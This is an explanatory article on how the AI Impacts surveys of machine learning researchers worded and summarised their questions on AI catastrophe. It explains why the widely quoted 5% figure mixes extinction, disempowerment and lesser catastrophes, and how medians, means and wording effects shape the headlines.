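# How AI researcher surveys separate extremely bad outcomes from human extinction

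## What the surveys are and how to read their numbers

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, sent them to people who had recently published research on machine learning. Many of the questions concern timing, such as when a machine will fold laundry as well as a shop employee does, or write a best-selling novel. A few concern how advanced AI might turn out for humanity. The number people quote most, a 5% chance that it turns out extremely badly, comes from those few questions.

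The 5% figure covers more than human extinction, though someone who sees it in a newspaper may take it as the chance that every human being dies. One question covers outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", so a respondent could answer it with a lesser catastrophe in mind, such as a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild. Others cover "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", where disempowerment means, roughly, that people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

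The most important difference here is whether humanity can recover. It can recover from the war, though after appalling losses, but not from extinction or permanent disempowerment. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025 that the answers leave unclear how much probability researchers put on literal extinction and how much on other very bad outcomes. She counts this ambiguity among the surveys' real weaknesses.

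### Severity distributions

Suppose a researcher called Ana sits down and divides 100% among four possible futures:

| Outcome | Ana's probability |
|---|---|
| No serious harm | 80% |
| Survivable catastrophe (a very large harm after which humanity continues and can recover) | 12% |
| Disempowerment | 5% |
| Extinction | 3% |

That division is her severity distribution, which spreads her probability over harms of different sizes, from none to extinction. A journalist could report several numbers from it as "Ana's estimate of AI risk". She puts the chance of human extinction at 3%, of extinction or disempowerment at 8%, and of any catastrophe, survivable or not, at 20%. These figures are consistent because each is the chance of an outcome at or above a different level of severity.

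Anyone with all three figures could rebuild Ana's table by subtraction. Taking 8 from 20 leaves 12% for survivable catastrophe, and taking 3 from 8 leaves 5% for disempowerment. A single figure isn't enough to do this. Suppose a second researcher, Ben, puts 92% on no serious harm, 8% on extinction and nothing in between. If a survey asks only for the chance of extinction or disempowerment, Ben and Ana both answer 8%, even though Ben thinks extinction is almost three times as likely as Ana does, and Ana thinks some sort of catastrophe is more than twice as likely as Ben does.

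The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys give single figures, each for the chance of an outcome past a threshold that the question's wording defines more or less clearly. None of the surveys asked respondents for the four-way split.

### How AI Impacts ran the surveys

The 2023 survey is the largest with published results, and the best documented. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal paper of October 2025, describes the sample. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from work published in 2022 at six leading venues: the conferences NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so author lists are a fair way to find those who are active. They found email addresses for 20,066 people, of which about 1,600 failed. At least one question was answered by 2,778 people,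 or 15% of those whose addresses worked.

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the team put the addresses in random order, then offered $50 to the first 1,003 people and nothing to the next 1,003. The first group responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone, including the second group. Respondents could give the money to charity instead. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes.

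The invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk or extinction, to keep people from opting in or out because of their opinions on the subject. Recipients could still have learned that the survey covered risk by following the emails' links to earlier surveys or looking up the researchers they named.

The earlier rounds were smaller and drew on fewer venues. In 2016, the team wrote to authors from two conferences, NIPS (since renamed NeurIPS) and ICML (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). Here too, the team offered a financial reward and kept the content of the survey out of the invitation. The second round, described in AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), used the same two conferences but only a random half of their authors, because another survey team took the other half.

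| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venues | 2 | 2 (random half of authors) | 6 |
| People contacted | 1,634 | about 4,271 | 20,066 |
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Questions naming extinction only as an example | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Questions directly about extinction or disempowerment | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The 2016 survey had no equivalent of the direct questions, so any trend in them starts in 2022. Completion rates also affect comparisons between years, because 73% of respondents reached the end in 2022, compared with 95% in 2023. The change of venues seems to matter less. Grace and colleagues found that the 2023 respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample. In October 2025, AI Impacts still described the results of the 2024 survey as "coming soon".

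The numbers in every round are guesses, which is what AI Impacts asked for. On the opening screen of the 2022 survey, it warned respondents that many questions involved substantial uncertainty and asked for their "current best guesses".

### High-level machine intelligence

Several questions depend on AI Impacts' own definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Later versions add instructions to ignore tasks where being human is itself the point, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI has therefore arrived once such machines are possible, even if nobody uses them.

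Grace and colleagues adapted this definition from an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, which asked about a machine able to do *most* human professions at least as well as a *typical* person. The newer definition is stricter because it requires machines to do everything better and more cheaply than people.

The definition of HLMI matters for the "extremely bad" figure because respondents are told to assume that HLMI will exist at some point. They divide 100% among five kinds of long-run impact, from extremely good to extremely bad. Their answers therefore describe a world in which machines outdo people at every task, even if they doubt it will ever exist.

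### Why different people got different questions

AI Impacts often writes two or three versions of a question and randomly assigns one to each respondent. Random assignment makes the groups otherwise similar, apart from chance differences, so if their answers clearly differ, the wording is the likely cause. Survey researchers call this a framing effect, a change in answers that comes from how a question is worded when its subject stays the same.

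The timing questions show how large these effects may be. In 2023, some respondents forecast when HLMI would arrive, and others forecast when "full automation of labor" would, meaning the point at which machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. In the combined forecasts, HLMI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2047, and full automation had a 50% chance of arriving by 2116.

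Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap of about 70 years. Framing may not be the only cause, because the two sets of questions differed in other ways. For instance, the automation group first had to think about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers.

The HLMI question allows a cleaner comparison. Half the group named the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, and half named the probability for a given year. Logically, both questions describe the same curve of probability over time. Yet the first half's answers put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, and the second half's put it 34 years away. If such a small change in wording can double a forecast, an estimated 5% chance of catastrophe also deserves some suspicion. The direct questions come in several versions for that reason.

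Because of the lottery, most respondents in 2023 never saw the one of the three direct questions that was about the next 100 years. It has 655 answers, under a quarter of the 2,778 respondents, which has been misread as a sign that the rest refused to answer, perhaps because they found the question silly. The other two versions have 1,321 and 661 answers, which brings the total to 2,637, or 95% of respondents. The "extremely bad" question went to everyone and has 2,704 answers, or 97%. According to AI Impacts, most questions went to between 5% and 50% of respondents, and on average 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. For the most-skipped question, about when machines could replace AI researchers, the figure was 90%.

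The one exception to random assignment was in 2022, when people who had taken part in the 2016 survey or a related 2019 survey got the same questions as before, so that AI Impacts could track how each person's views changed.

A small random sample represents the whole group fairly, but its average is less precise than a large sample's. Only 149 people answered the most general of the direct questions in 2022, compared with 1,321 in 2023. In the preprint of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) give the standard deviation of the answers, a measure of their spread, as about 22 percentage points in 2022 and 23 in 2023. Dividing the standard deviation by the square root of the number of answers gives the typical error of the average, which is about 1.8 points for 2022 and 0.6 for 2023. A two-point shift in the average between those years could therefore easily be chance.

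### Median, mean and threshold share

Once the answers are in, somebody has to boil them down, and the choice of method changes the headline. Here are ten invented answers to a question about the chance of a very bad outcome, in order of size:

0%, 1%, 1%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 15%, 40%

The median is the middle answer (here, the midpoint between the fifth and the sixth), which is 5%. The mean is the sum divided by ten, which is 9%. Four of the ten people gave at least 10%. So one newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 1-in-20 risk, another that researchers on average put the risk at nearly twice that, and a third that 40% of researchers see a risk of 1 in 10 or more. These invented figures resemble the real answers to the "extremely bad" question in 2023, which had a median of 5%, a mean of 9% and a 38% share at 10% or above.

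The three measures also react to different changes in the data:

| Change to the ten answers | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9% | 40% |
| The 40% becomes 90% | 5% | 14% | 40% |
| Both 10% answers become 9% | 5% | 8.8% | 20% |

In the second row, one person gives a much higher answer, and only the mean changes. In the third row, two people lower their answers by one percentage point, which halves the threshold share but barely changes the other two measures. People tend to pick round numbers when guessing probabilities, so many answers may well be exactly 10%. In that case, it matters a good deal whether a report says "at least 10%" or "more than 10%". In the unaltered list, the share is 40% under the first wording and 20% under the second. Grace and colleagues use both phrases when describing their direct questions, but their chart label, "10%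 or higher", shows that they mean "at least 10%".

Which measure is best depends on what the reader wants to know. The median describes a typical respondent, and a small group of alarmed or dismissive people can't move it far. But it doesn't show how much respondents disagree. Ten answers of 5% would have the same median as the list above. The mean suits a reader who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and wants a single probability to act on, but a few very high answers can raise it a lot. The threshold share is the percentage of respondents whose answers reach a given level. It is easy to misread as a probability, for example by taking "38% gave at least a 10% chance" to mean that the outcome has a 38% chance of happening.

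Medians also need not sum to 100%, which matters to anyone building a severity distribution from published results. On the five-category question in 2023, each respondent divided 100% among the categories, so the five means sum to 100%, but the five medians sum to 75%.

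## The question about "extremely bad" outcomes

The 5% figure comes from one question, which AI Impacts asked in the same words in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Respondents assume that HLMI "will at some point exist" and say how positive or negative they expect "the overall impact of this to be on humanity, in the long run", by dividing 100% among five kinds of impact. The best is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as an example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as an example. The three in between, which have no examples, are "on balance good", "more or less neutral" and "on balance bad".

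### What respondents had to assume

Because respondents assume that HLMI will exist, their answers can be higher than their overall estimate of the risk. For example, a researcher might think there is a 60% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 5% chance that it would turn out extremely badly if it did. She would answer 5%, but her estimate of the chance that HLMI arrives and turns out extremely badly is 60% of 5%, or 3%.

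The assumption also leaves out harm from weaker systems. If terrorists used a chatbot to design a virus that killed everyone next year, HLMI would never exist, so strictly speaking this question would not cover those deaths. The most general of the direct questions would cover them, because it is about "future AI advances" of any kind.

Respondents also have to judge the overall impact in the long run. That means adding up the good and the bad over a period that AI Impacts doesn't specify, which could be fifty years or a million. AI Impacts doesn't specify a point of comparison either. Presumably the impact of HLMI is the difference between a world with it and one without it, but a respondent might just as well compare the future with the present.

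The five numbers must sum to 100%, so each respondent's answer is a full probability distribution, much like Ana's table of four futures. But Ana's futures are ordered by how much harm they involve, while the survey's five categories are ordered by how good the net result is. A terrible event followed by a splendid recovery would be high on Ana's scale of harm but could fall almost anywhere on the survey's scale.

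### The earlier version by Müller and Bostrom

The question goes back to the survey that Müller and Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, which was also the starting point for the definition of HLMI. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about expert surveys, they called their worst outcome an "existential catastrophe" instead, and respondents in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance that AI would cause one at around 20%, while those in ordinary technical AI research put it at around 7%.

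Philosophers use "existential catastrophe" for human extinction and for anything else that permanently ruins humanity's prospects. The war with a billion dead doesn't qualify, because humanity recovers. AI Impacts' label is easier to understand for a machine learning researcher who doesn't know the philosophers' term, but it gives an example instead of a threshold such as permanence. The older 7% and the newer 5% don't form a trend, because the surveys used different labels and different definitions of HLMI.

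### Results from 2016, 2022 and 2023

Each cell in the first five rows of this table gives the median answer, then the mean. The last three rows cover only the "extremely bad" category.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% / 27% | 10% / 24% | 10% / 23% |
| On balance good | 25% / 30% | 20% / 26% | 25% / 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% / 20% | 15% / 18% | 20% / 21% |
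| On balance bad | 10% / 14% | 10% / 17% | 15% / 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% / 9% | 5% / 14% | 5% / 9% |
| Share giving "extremely bad" 0% | – | 25% | 36% or less |
| Share giving it at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |
| Share giving it at least 50% | 3% | 9% | about 10% or less |

A dash marks a number missing from AI Impacts' main write-ups. The two limits for 2023 follow from other results. Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents gave some probability to both the best and the worst category, so at most 36% gave the worst one 0%. They also report in the preprint that one in ten gave it at least 25%, so at most one in ten gave it at least 50%. Readers can calculate the exact figures from the anonymized answers, which are public.

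The 5% figure is the median probability that respondents to the 2016 survey gave to an extremely catastrophic outcome. The Astral Codex Ten post instead presents it as the share of experts who predicted such an outcome. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains the distinction. Only 3% of the 2016 respondents thought the outcome at least as likely as not.

In every round, respondents on average gave the two good categories more probability than the two bad ones. The combined means were 57% good and 23% bad in 2016, 50% and 31% in 2022, and 52% and 27% in 2023. The mean for "extremely bad" was the same in 2023 as in 2016, but respondents were more pessimistic overall because the mean for "on balance bad" had risen from 14% to 18%.

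Many respondents saw both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes as real possibilities. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of this group still gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad". Among those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely good".

### Why the mean fell and the median didn't

The mean probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes rose from 9% in 2016 to 14% in 2022, then fell back to 9% about a year later. The median stayed at 5%.

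High answers explain much of the rise. In 2022, the 9% of respondents who gave at least 50% contributed at least 4.5 points (9% of 50) to the 14-point mean. If they had all said 5% instead, the mean would have been about 10% or lower, and the median would still have been 5%. AI Impacts called this group the most notable change since 2016 and nicknamed it the "new big black bar of doom" because of how it looked on the chart.

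The median is hard to shift because people tend to choose round numbers. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave at least 5% and 38% gave at least 10%. So a fifth gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and most of them probably answered exactly 5%. The median stays at 5% as long as the middle respondent is one of those who gave that answer.

In 2022, 48% of the 559 respondents put the probability of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. If about a dozen others had done the same, the median would have been 10% instead of 5%, and newspapers could have reported that the typical researcher's estimate had doubled in six years. The unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that researchers' opinions stayed the same.

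The median for "extremely bad" also stuck at 5% in every group when Grace and colleagues split the 2023 respondents by workplace, region and how much they had thought about the subject. The groups may still have disagreed. Another of their tables shows that 71% of the people who had thought a lot about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the category more than 10%, against 34% of those who had thought about them only a little. If both tables describe the same people, one of them must contain a mistake, because a group in which 71% answer above 10% can't have a median of 5%.

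The share of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, too large a drop to put down to chance. If opinion had stayed the same, samples of 559 and 2,704 people would typically differ by two or three points. Respondents in 2023 also didn't simply apply the word "extremely" more strictly. If they had, the mean for "on balance bad" should have risen by the 5 points that "extremely bad" lost, but it rose by only 1. The means for "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" rose by 3 points each.

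The wider pool of venues may be part of the explanation. Grace and colleagues found similar opinions among authors from the old and new venues, but the detailed comparison they published covers only when AI will reach various milestones, not how good or bad the results will be.

Authors from the two original conferences made up 58% of the 2023 respondents. If they had still averaged 14%, the other respondents would have had to average about 2% for the overall mean to fall to 9%. A gap that wide seems unlikely, because the two groups gave nearly the same dates for most milestones. The new venues therefore probably explain at most part of the fall.

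Who reached the question may also matter. In 2022, only 76% of the people who started the survey answered the question, compared with 97% in 2023. If those who answered in 2022 were more worried about AI than those who didn't, that year's mean was too high. AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions in 2023, which can influence answers.

Grace and colleagues report the fall but don't explain it. The fall is weak evidence that researchers had become less worried, especially since the average answers to the direct questions hardly changed between the two years.

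### The surveys of 2019 and 2024

Between the first two rounds, a different team asked almost the same question and got a lower median. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, ran their survey mostly in the autumn of 2019. They contacted the 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018 and recontacted the 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey. Across both groups, 373 people answered the question about long-run impact. Their medians, from best category to worst, were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%.

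The biggest difference in wording was the definition of machine intelligence. Zhang and colleagues asked the new participants about *human*-level machine intelligence, which exists once machines can together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The AI Impacts definition requires machines to do *every* task better and more cheaply. Perhaps people see less danger in machines that still leave a tenth of the work to humans. But the 373 respondents also included people who had taken the 2016 survey and got the original definition, so the 2% combines answers based on two slightly different definitions.

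I would be wrong to call this a dip in concern between 2016 and 2022.

The other four medians are close to those of 2016. A change from 5% to 2% is a single step for people who choose among answers like 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. AI Impacts describes the question as similar but not identical to its own.

The 2024 survey should eventually give a better idea of the trend. In *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, AlexChalk (2025) asked an online forum for figures more recent than those from 2023. Grace replied on 30 July 2025 that the 2024 results "should be out soon", but they had still not appeared that October. At that point, the newest published answers to both this question and the direct ones were from October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT launched.

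### Where "bad" ends and "extremely bad" begins

An extremely bad outcome is also bad on balance, so respondents have to treat "on balance bad" as meaning bad but not extremely bad. AI Impacts doesn't tell them where to draw the line. Two researchers might both see a 10% chance that AI leads to two centuries of worldwide dictatorship before people win back their freedom, and no chance of anything worse. One might call that extremely bad and answer 10%, while the other might reserve the worst category for outcomes on the scale of extinction and answer 0%. They expect the same things from AI and differ only in how they use "extremely bad", but someone reading the results would think one was more worried than the other.

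Respondents put a good deal of probability near this undefined boundary between "on balance bad" and "extremely bad". In 2023, "on balance bad" had a mean of 18%, twice the 9% for "extremely bad". If respondents had classed a third of that 18% as "extremely bad" instead, the mean for the worst category would have risen to 15% with no change in what anyone expected to happen.

AI Impacts has described the category in more than one way. Its summary of the *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) says the median researcher sees a 5% chance of AI being "extremely bad on net". A few lines later, it describes the same 5% as the chance of outcomes near "human extinction" levels of bad. The first description includes many disasters that the second would exclude.

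Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, acknowledged that the levels of badness "seemed ambiguous in retrospect", and added the first direct questions for that reason. The medians for these questions were 5% and 10%. She took this as a sign that respondents to the older question had not just been thinking of "merely disastrous" outcomes. This is weak evidence, because two questions can share a median of 5% while covering different sets of outcomes, particularly when many people answer in round numbers.

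Grace and colleagues go further in the abstract of the 2025 paper. They include the 38% of respondents who gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 10% chance among those who gave that chance to "outcomes as bad as human extinction". The question did not require respondents to have anything that bad in mind.

### A pandemic that humanity survives

Suppose an HLMI system causes a pandemic that kills 100 million people, a little over 1% of everyone alive. Humanity recovers, and over the following centuries people become healthier, richer and freer than they have ever been. A respondent who foresaw all of this in detail would still have to decide where to put it, and could defend any of the five categories:

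| Category | Reasoning that leads there |
|---|---|
| Extremely good | HLMI made centuries of flourishing possible, and they outweigh the deaths many times over |
| On balance good | The benefits outweigh the deaths, but a history with 100 million victims can't be "extremely good" |
| More or less neutral | Humanity would have prospered without HLMI too, and after a few centuries the pandemic has left little trace |
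| On balance bad | Humanity would have prospered without HLMI too, so its main contribution was 100 million deaths |
| Extremely bad | No later benefit can make up for killing 100 million people |

The respondents in these rows agree about the pandemic but disagree about ethics and about how much of the good centuries to credit to HLMI. Their answers can differ so widely because the question is about the net long-run result, and the worst event along the way is only one part of that.

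A researcher can therefore give a low answer and still see a high chance of catastrophe. Someone who sees a 30% chance of this pandemic, but classes it as "on balance good", can put 0% on both bad categories without contradicting herself. Some of the 25% who gave "extremely bad" 0% in 2022 may have reasoned this way.

Researchers do worry about disasters of this type. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 respondents how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. When asked about AI helping dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern. As Grace and colleagues point out, people may be concerned about a scenario because it is likely or because it would be disastrous, so the 73% can't be converted into a probability.

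Extinction is much easier to classify, because no later recovery can offset it. Nearly every respondent would presumably count it as "extremely bad". So if someone who answers consistently gives "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance, their probability that HLMI wipes out humanity could be anything from 0% to 5%, depending on what else they count as extremely bad.

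## The questions about extinction or disempowerment

To pin down what "extremely bad" meant, Grace added two direct questions in 2022, and AI Impacts added a third in 2023. In all three, respondents give the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Only the cause and the time limit vary:

- The general version is about "future AI advances" causing this outcome.
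- The control version is about "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing it.
- The 100-year version is about "future AI advances" causing it "within the next 100 years".

Nobody saw more than one version. The question came at the end of the survey, after the one about "extremely bad" outcomes.

Grace and colleagues asked several versions of the question, partly to learn how much different scenarios worry researchers and partly to learn how much wording affects the answers. These two effects are hard to separate. If people give a lower probability for the next 100 years than for all time, they may think some of the danger lies further off, or the mention of a deadline may have changed how they answered. The version about losing control of AI is a better test of wording, because losing control is one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more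 likely than all the ways combined.

### What counts as disempowerment

These questions have a clearer threshold than "extremely bad" because the outcome has to be permanent and about as severe as extinction. If humanity recovers, a pandemic that kills 100 million people doesn't count, and neither does a war that kills a billion, however a respondent weighs those deaths against later benefits.

It is still unclear whether some cases count as disempowerment, because AI Impacts did not define the term in its 2022 questionnaire, though it repeated the definition of HLMI in several sets of questions. Respondents saw a one-sentence question with a blank for a percentage.

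According to the FAQ from AI Impacts, the wording goes beyond extinction because the team cares about any scenario that is "effectively the end of humanity". A collapse that left a few thousand people alive with no hope of rebuilding would surely qualify. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a world run by AI systems where people live long and comfortable lives but can never take back control. One researcher might think this about as bad as extinction, while another might find it fairly pleasant.

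Permanent dictatorship is also hard to classify. If a small group used AI to rule everyone else forever, almost everybody would lose control over the future, but a few members of the human species would still have it. In 2023, 73% of respondents who rated a similar scenario, in which authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, thought it deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

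### What researchers answered

| | General, 2022 | General, 2023 | Control, 2022 | Control, 2023 | 100-year, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of answers | 149 | 1,321 | 162 | 661 | 655 |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.7% | 16.2% | 20.5% | 19.4% | 14.4% |
| Standard deviation (points) | 22.1 | 23 | 26.2 | 26 | 22.2 |
| Interquartile range (points) | 19 | 19 | 29 | 29 | 19.9 |
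| Share giving at least 10% | – | 47% | – | 51% | 41% |

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the answers. A dash marks a share missing from the published papers.

The means are two to four times the medians because some respondents gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that answers to the general version in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, with the middle 90% between 0% and 70%. So about one respondent in twenty gave 70% or more, and their answers contributed at least 3.5 points (5% of 70) to the mean of 16.2%. When Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%.

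The researchers' answers vary so widely that "AI researchers think there is a 5% chance" describes hardly anyone's opinion well. At least one in twenty saw no risk, and about as many thought the outcome was much more likely than not.

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean rose by half a point for the general version and fell by about one point for the control version. But there were so few answers in 2022 that this comparison could easily have missed a real change of three or four points.

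The 100-year limit made little difference. The mean answer was 14.4%, compared with 16.2% for the general version. That gap of 1.8 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points, so it could be chance. If the gap is real, respondents on average placed about nine-tenths of the total risk within the next century. That would make sense if they expect HLMI within a few decades and think the danger starts then. But the answers would look similar if respondents paid little attention to the deadline, or if those who got the general version had roughly a century in mind.

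### Why loss of control got a higher probability than AI in general

In both years, the median was 10% for the control version and 5% for the general version. The control version covers only some of the outcomes that the general version covers, so with randomly assigned groups its answers should have been lower, or at most equal. No single respondent contradicted himself, because different groups answered the two versions.

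Grace called the result "weirdly more" when she first reported it. AI Impacts suggested that the difference could be noise, with the control version happening to go to more worried people, or that it could come from the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits one's picture of the world.

The calculation below, which is not AI Impacts' own, checks whether the gap between two averages could be due to noise. It needs only the published means, standard deviations and numbers of answers. The typical error of the gap is the square root of the sum of the two averages' squared typical errors.

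| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the means | 20.5 − 15.7 = 4.8 | 19.4 − 16.2 = 3.2 |
| Typical error, control version | 26.2 / √162 = 2.06 | 26 / √661 = 1.01 |
| Typical error, general version | 22.1 / √149 = 1.81 | 23 / √1,321 = 0.63 |
| Typical error of the gap | √(2.06² + 1.81²) = 2.7 | √(1.01² + 0.63²) = 1.2 |
| Gap divided by its typical error | 1.8 | 2.7 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two versions' means. If the versions had the same mean, a gap as large as the one in 2023 would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred surveys, and a gap as large as the one in 2022 in about one in twelve. The 2022 result is weak evidence on its own, but the gap was in the same direction as in the much larger 2023 survey.

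The test also makes chance look like a more plausible explanation than it is, because it assumes that the two averages should be equal. They would be equal only if respondents thought that loss of control was the only way for AI to bring about the outcome. Anyone who also worries about terrorists or dictators using perfectly obedient AI should give a lower answer to the control version. If loss of control made up three-quarters of the total risk, for example, the control version's mean in 2023 should have been about 12%. Chance would then have to explain a gap of 7 points, about six times the typical error.

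#### Why the medians differ by a factor of two

The medians make the difference look larger than it is. Grace suggested in 2022 that the middle respondent was close to the divide between 5% and 10%, and the 2023 results fit that. For the control version, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%, but it would have been 5% if about ten of the 661 had answered 5% instead. For the general version, 47% gave at least 10%, and the median would have risen to 10% if about forty of the 1,321 had answered 10% instead of a lower number.

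As on the "extremely bad" question, respondents favor round numbers, so a small difference in opinion can either leave the median unchanged or double it. The shares of respondents giving at least 10% differ by only about 4 percentage points, with a typical error of about 2.4 points, so this difference alone wouldn't rule out chance.

The same caution applies to comparisons between groups. On the direct questions, Grace and colleagues found a median of 10% among respondents who took their first degree in Asia and 5% among those who took it in North America or Europe. The first group may be twice as worried, or slightly more of its members may have picked 10%. The median was 9% among respondents who had thought a lot about the subject and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Academics and people in industry both had a median of 5%.

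The medians also show that these shares include answers of exactly 10%, although Grace and colleagues wrote "greater than 10%" in both the preprint and the journal version. If 51% had answered more than 10% on the control version, the median would have been above 10%. It was exactly 10%, so the chart label, "10% or higher", must be right.

#### How the wording could have raised the answers

Psychologists have known for decades that experts can rate a detailed story as more likely than a vague one. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) pointed out in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that such ratings break a rule of probability, because two things can't be more likely to happen together than either of them is to happen at all. They argued that people break this rule when the combination fits their picture of the world better than one of its parts does.

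One of their experiments, which the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes, closely resembles the AI survey. In July 1982, 115 professional analysts at a forecasting congress took part in two groups. One group judged how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. The other judged how likely it was that Russia would invade Poland *and* that relations would be suspended. The countries could also suspend relations without an invasion, so the second group should have given lower estimates, but it gave higher ones. An invasion provides a reason for the suspension, and people find an event easier to believe in when they can see why it would happen.

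The phrase "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" could work in the same way, because it begins to explain how AI could end or permanently disempower humanity. Someone who gets the general version of the question has to think of a way on their own, and if nothing comes to mind within a few seconds, 1% may seem about right.

Respondents may also have understood the control version in different ways. For example, if asked "What is the chance of brake failure causing a crash on this journey?", most people would take into account that brakes rarely fail. But a few might assume that the brakes have failed and estimate the chance of a crash in that case.

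A researcher might see a 20% chance that humans lose control of AI, and a 50% chance that this would lead to extinction or disempowerment. Her answer to the control version should then be 10% (50% of 20%). If she assumes that control has already been lost, she will answer 50%. If just 8% of respondents answered 50% instead of 10%, the mean would rise by 3.2 points, which is the whole gap in 2023.

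The interquartile ranges give this idea a little support. The general version's range of 19 points would fit quartiles of 1% and 20%, and the control version's range of 29 points would fit quartiles of 1% and 30%. If those are the actual quartiles, less worried respondents answered both versions similarly, and the difference comes mostly from higher answers. Even so, this doesn't show that anyone misread the question. In 2022, AI Impacts gave respondents an optional box for comments on how they had interpreted the question, and those comments would be a good place to check.

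Whatever its cause, the anomaly weakens the argument in AI Impacts' FAQ that the narrower versions of the question set a minimum for the general one. If researchers see at least a 5% chance of the outcome within 100 years, the argument goes, they must see at least a 5% chance of it happening at any time. This reasoning is sound for a single person, but applied to the control version it would set the minimum at 10%, and the people who were asked the general version had a median of 5%. That 5% fairly summarizes the answers of those 1,321 people. The other two groups' answers do little to confirm it, because a person's answer to one version is a poor guide to how they would have answered another.

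### What the answers show about extinction alone

No version of the question measures the probability of extinction alone. Each version joins extinction and disempowerment with "or", so a consistent respondent reports their combined probability, as Ana and Ben do with their 8%.

Extinction can't be more likely than extinction or disempowerment, so the answers set an upper limit on the probability respondents could consistently give to extinction. If AI Impacts had asked the same 1,321 people about extinction alone, and they had answered consistently, the median would have been at most 5% and the mean at most 16.2%. The answers set no lower limit above zero, because all of them could have been thinking only of disempowerment.

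In its FAQ, AI Impacts mentions some evidence that literal extinction makes up a small part of the total. Some respondents wrote comments about risks other than extinction, and AI researchers often seem more concerned about other things. This evidence is weak, since the comments come from people who chose to write them and the rest is an impression from conversations. The surveys don't show whether the typical researcher's 5% includes 4 percentage points for extinction or 0.1.

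Someone deciding whether AI safety deserves more money may think extinction and disempowerment about equally worth preventing. The distinction matters more when deciding how to spend the money, because the two could have different causes. A government worried mainly about extinction might start with laboratories that can make viruses to order, while one worried mainly about disempowerment might pay more attention to which decisions people hand over to machines and whether they can take them back.

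### How "or disempowerment" disappeared from the headlines

AI Impacts itself often left out disempowerment when labelling these questions. It labelled the 2022 questions "Extinction" in the survey software, published the results for the general version under the heading "Extinction from AI", and in 2023 put all three versions under "Human extinction". The matching section of the journal paper is titled "How Likely Is AI to Cause Human Extinction?" The full wording always appears soon after these headings, but a reader in a hurry could easily miss why it matters.

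Many reporters also left out disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of early January 2024 were all variations on the theme that "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance artificial intelligence could wipe out humanity". The researchers' 5% covered both extinction and disempowerment, so someone who put 1% on extinction and 4% on disempowerment would have answered 5%.

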